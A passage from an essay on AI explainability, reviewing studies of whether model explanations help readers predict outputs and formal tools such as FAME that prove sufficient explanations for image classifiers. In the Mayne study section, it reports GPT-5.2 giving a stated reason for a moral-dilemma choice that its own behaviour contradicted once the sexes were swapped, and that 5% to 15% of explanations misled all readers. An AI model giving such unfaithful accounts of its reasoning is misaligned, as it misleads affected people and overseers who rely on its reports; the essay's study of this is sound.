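| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
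| Different word for the key term | 76% | 80% |
| Stronger or weaker quantity word ("all", "some") | 82% | 84% |

The table covers 700 questions. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the overall gain would be about 2.6 points, so chance could easily account for a two-point rise. The explanation also always came on the second attempt, and a second look alone might have helped. The increase in confidence is much larger than the increase in accuracy justifies.

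The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. However, an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs misled one volunteer, who wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and explanations raised these judges' scores by about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on the judge. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as an error, whereas people had to answer. For one kind of question, the weaker judge guessed 54% of the time without explanations and 88% of the time with them, but its guesses were about 86% accurate either way. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from the judges answering more often.

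In a larger study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most cases described a person by a handful of features, much like a loan application, and the model had to predict something such as heart disease or income. Five other language models played the part of the reader. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that explanations delivered:

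$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

A rise from 70% to 80% would score about 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried information.

Most of the explanations' benefit came from a plausible account of why anyone might give the model's answer, rather than information from inside the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Averaged within each model family, the models' own explanations scored 30% to 36% and the substitutes scored 28% to 33%, a consistent but small difference.

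Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would avoid active intervention when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although the numbers were still equal.

GPT-5.2's stated reason does not meet the standard of a sufficient answer, because the same reason applied to both cases and the model chose differently between them. These studies measure only whether explanations help on average, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. A rejected applicant who reads a fluent reason for the decision cannot tell whether it is among the 5% to 15% that are misleading.

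### Letting a program find the answer

A program can instead search for the answer and prove that it is sufficient. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that classify images, by searching for a set of pixels that fixes the prediction while the other pixels vary.

Testing pixels one at a time is slow. Testing them separately and then dropping all those that seemed unnecessary is unsafe, because two pixels may each be unnecessary only while the other stays. For example, if an application has two of the bank's warning signs, the bank will still flag it if either sign is removed, but not if both are.

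FAME therefore calculates a worst case for a whole group. Suppose the network scores an image 5 points higher as a "7" than as a "1", and that varying three pixels could reduce this lead by at most 2, 1.5 and 1 points. The lead can't fall below 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, so all three can vary together, provided the "7" also stays ahead of every other digit. The program uses cautious limits like these because exact calculations quickly become infeasible for realistic networks. As a result, any set it reports as sufficient is sufficient, but the set may include pixels that an exact method would drop.

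*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes another way to save work. The program starts with a much smaller version of the network and adds detail as needed until it reaches an answer that is provably sufficient and irreducible for the original network.

There is a good case for accepting such answers. An applicant wants to know what decided her application, and a proof that her debt and lack of a guarantor were enough to decide it is more useful to her than trying to read the weights herself. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev would agree, even though their test does not allow automated analysis, because *No silver bullet* concludes that even decision trees need automated explanation.

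FAME's guarantee is limited because it lets the other pixels vary only within a chosen range around the original image, whereas a full abductive explanation lets them take any value. On a loan application, a full explanation would mean that the applicant's debt decided the outcome whatever their income, while FAME's would mean that it did so as long as their income didn't change by more than $100. Scale is also a problem. The advance that Boumazouza and colleagues emphasise is an approximate result for a network that classifies photographs 32 pixels wide, which is far smaller than a language model with a billion weights.

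A proved answer can also be useless to the person who gets it. She may learn nothing from a list of 300 pixels, even if none can be removed. Unlike the loan rules, an explanation of one case doesn't equip her to work out the next. She also has to trust the software, a concern Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves raised about the program McTavish and colleagues used to simplify trees.

Automated explanation is a reasonable substitute when someone needs the reason for one prediction, understands the features, and cares only about changes to the input that the explanation's guarantee covers. It doesn't make the network comprehensible, because she still can't work out the reason herself. Published weights are useful here in a way they aren't to someone working by hand, because an applicant who doubts a bank's explanation can have someone else run a different program on the same network.
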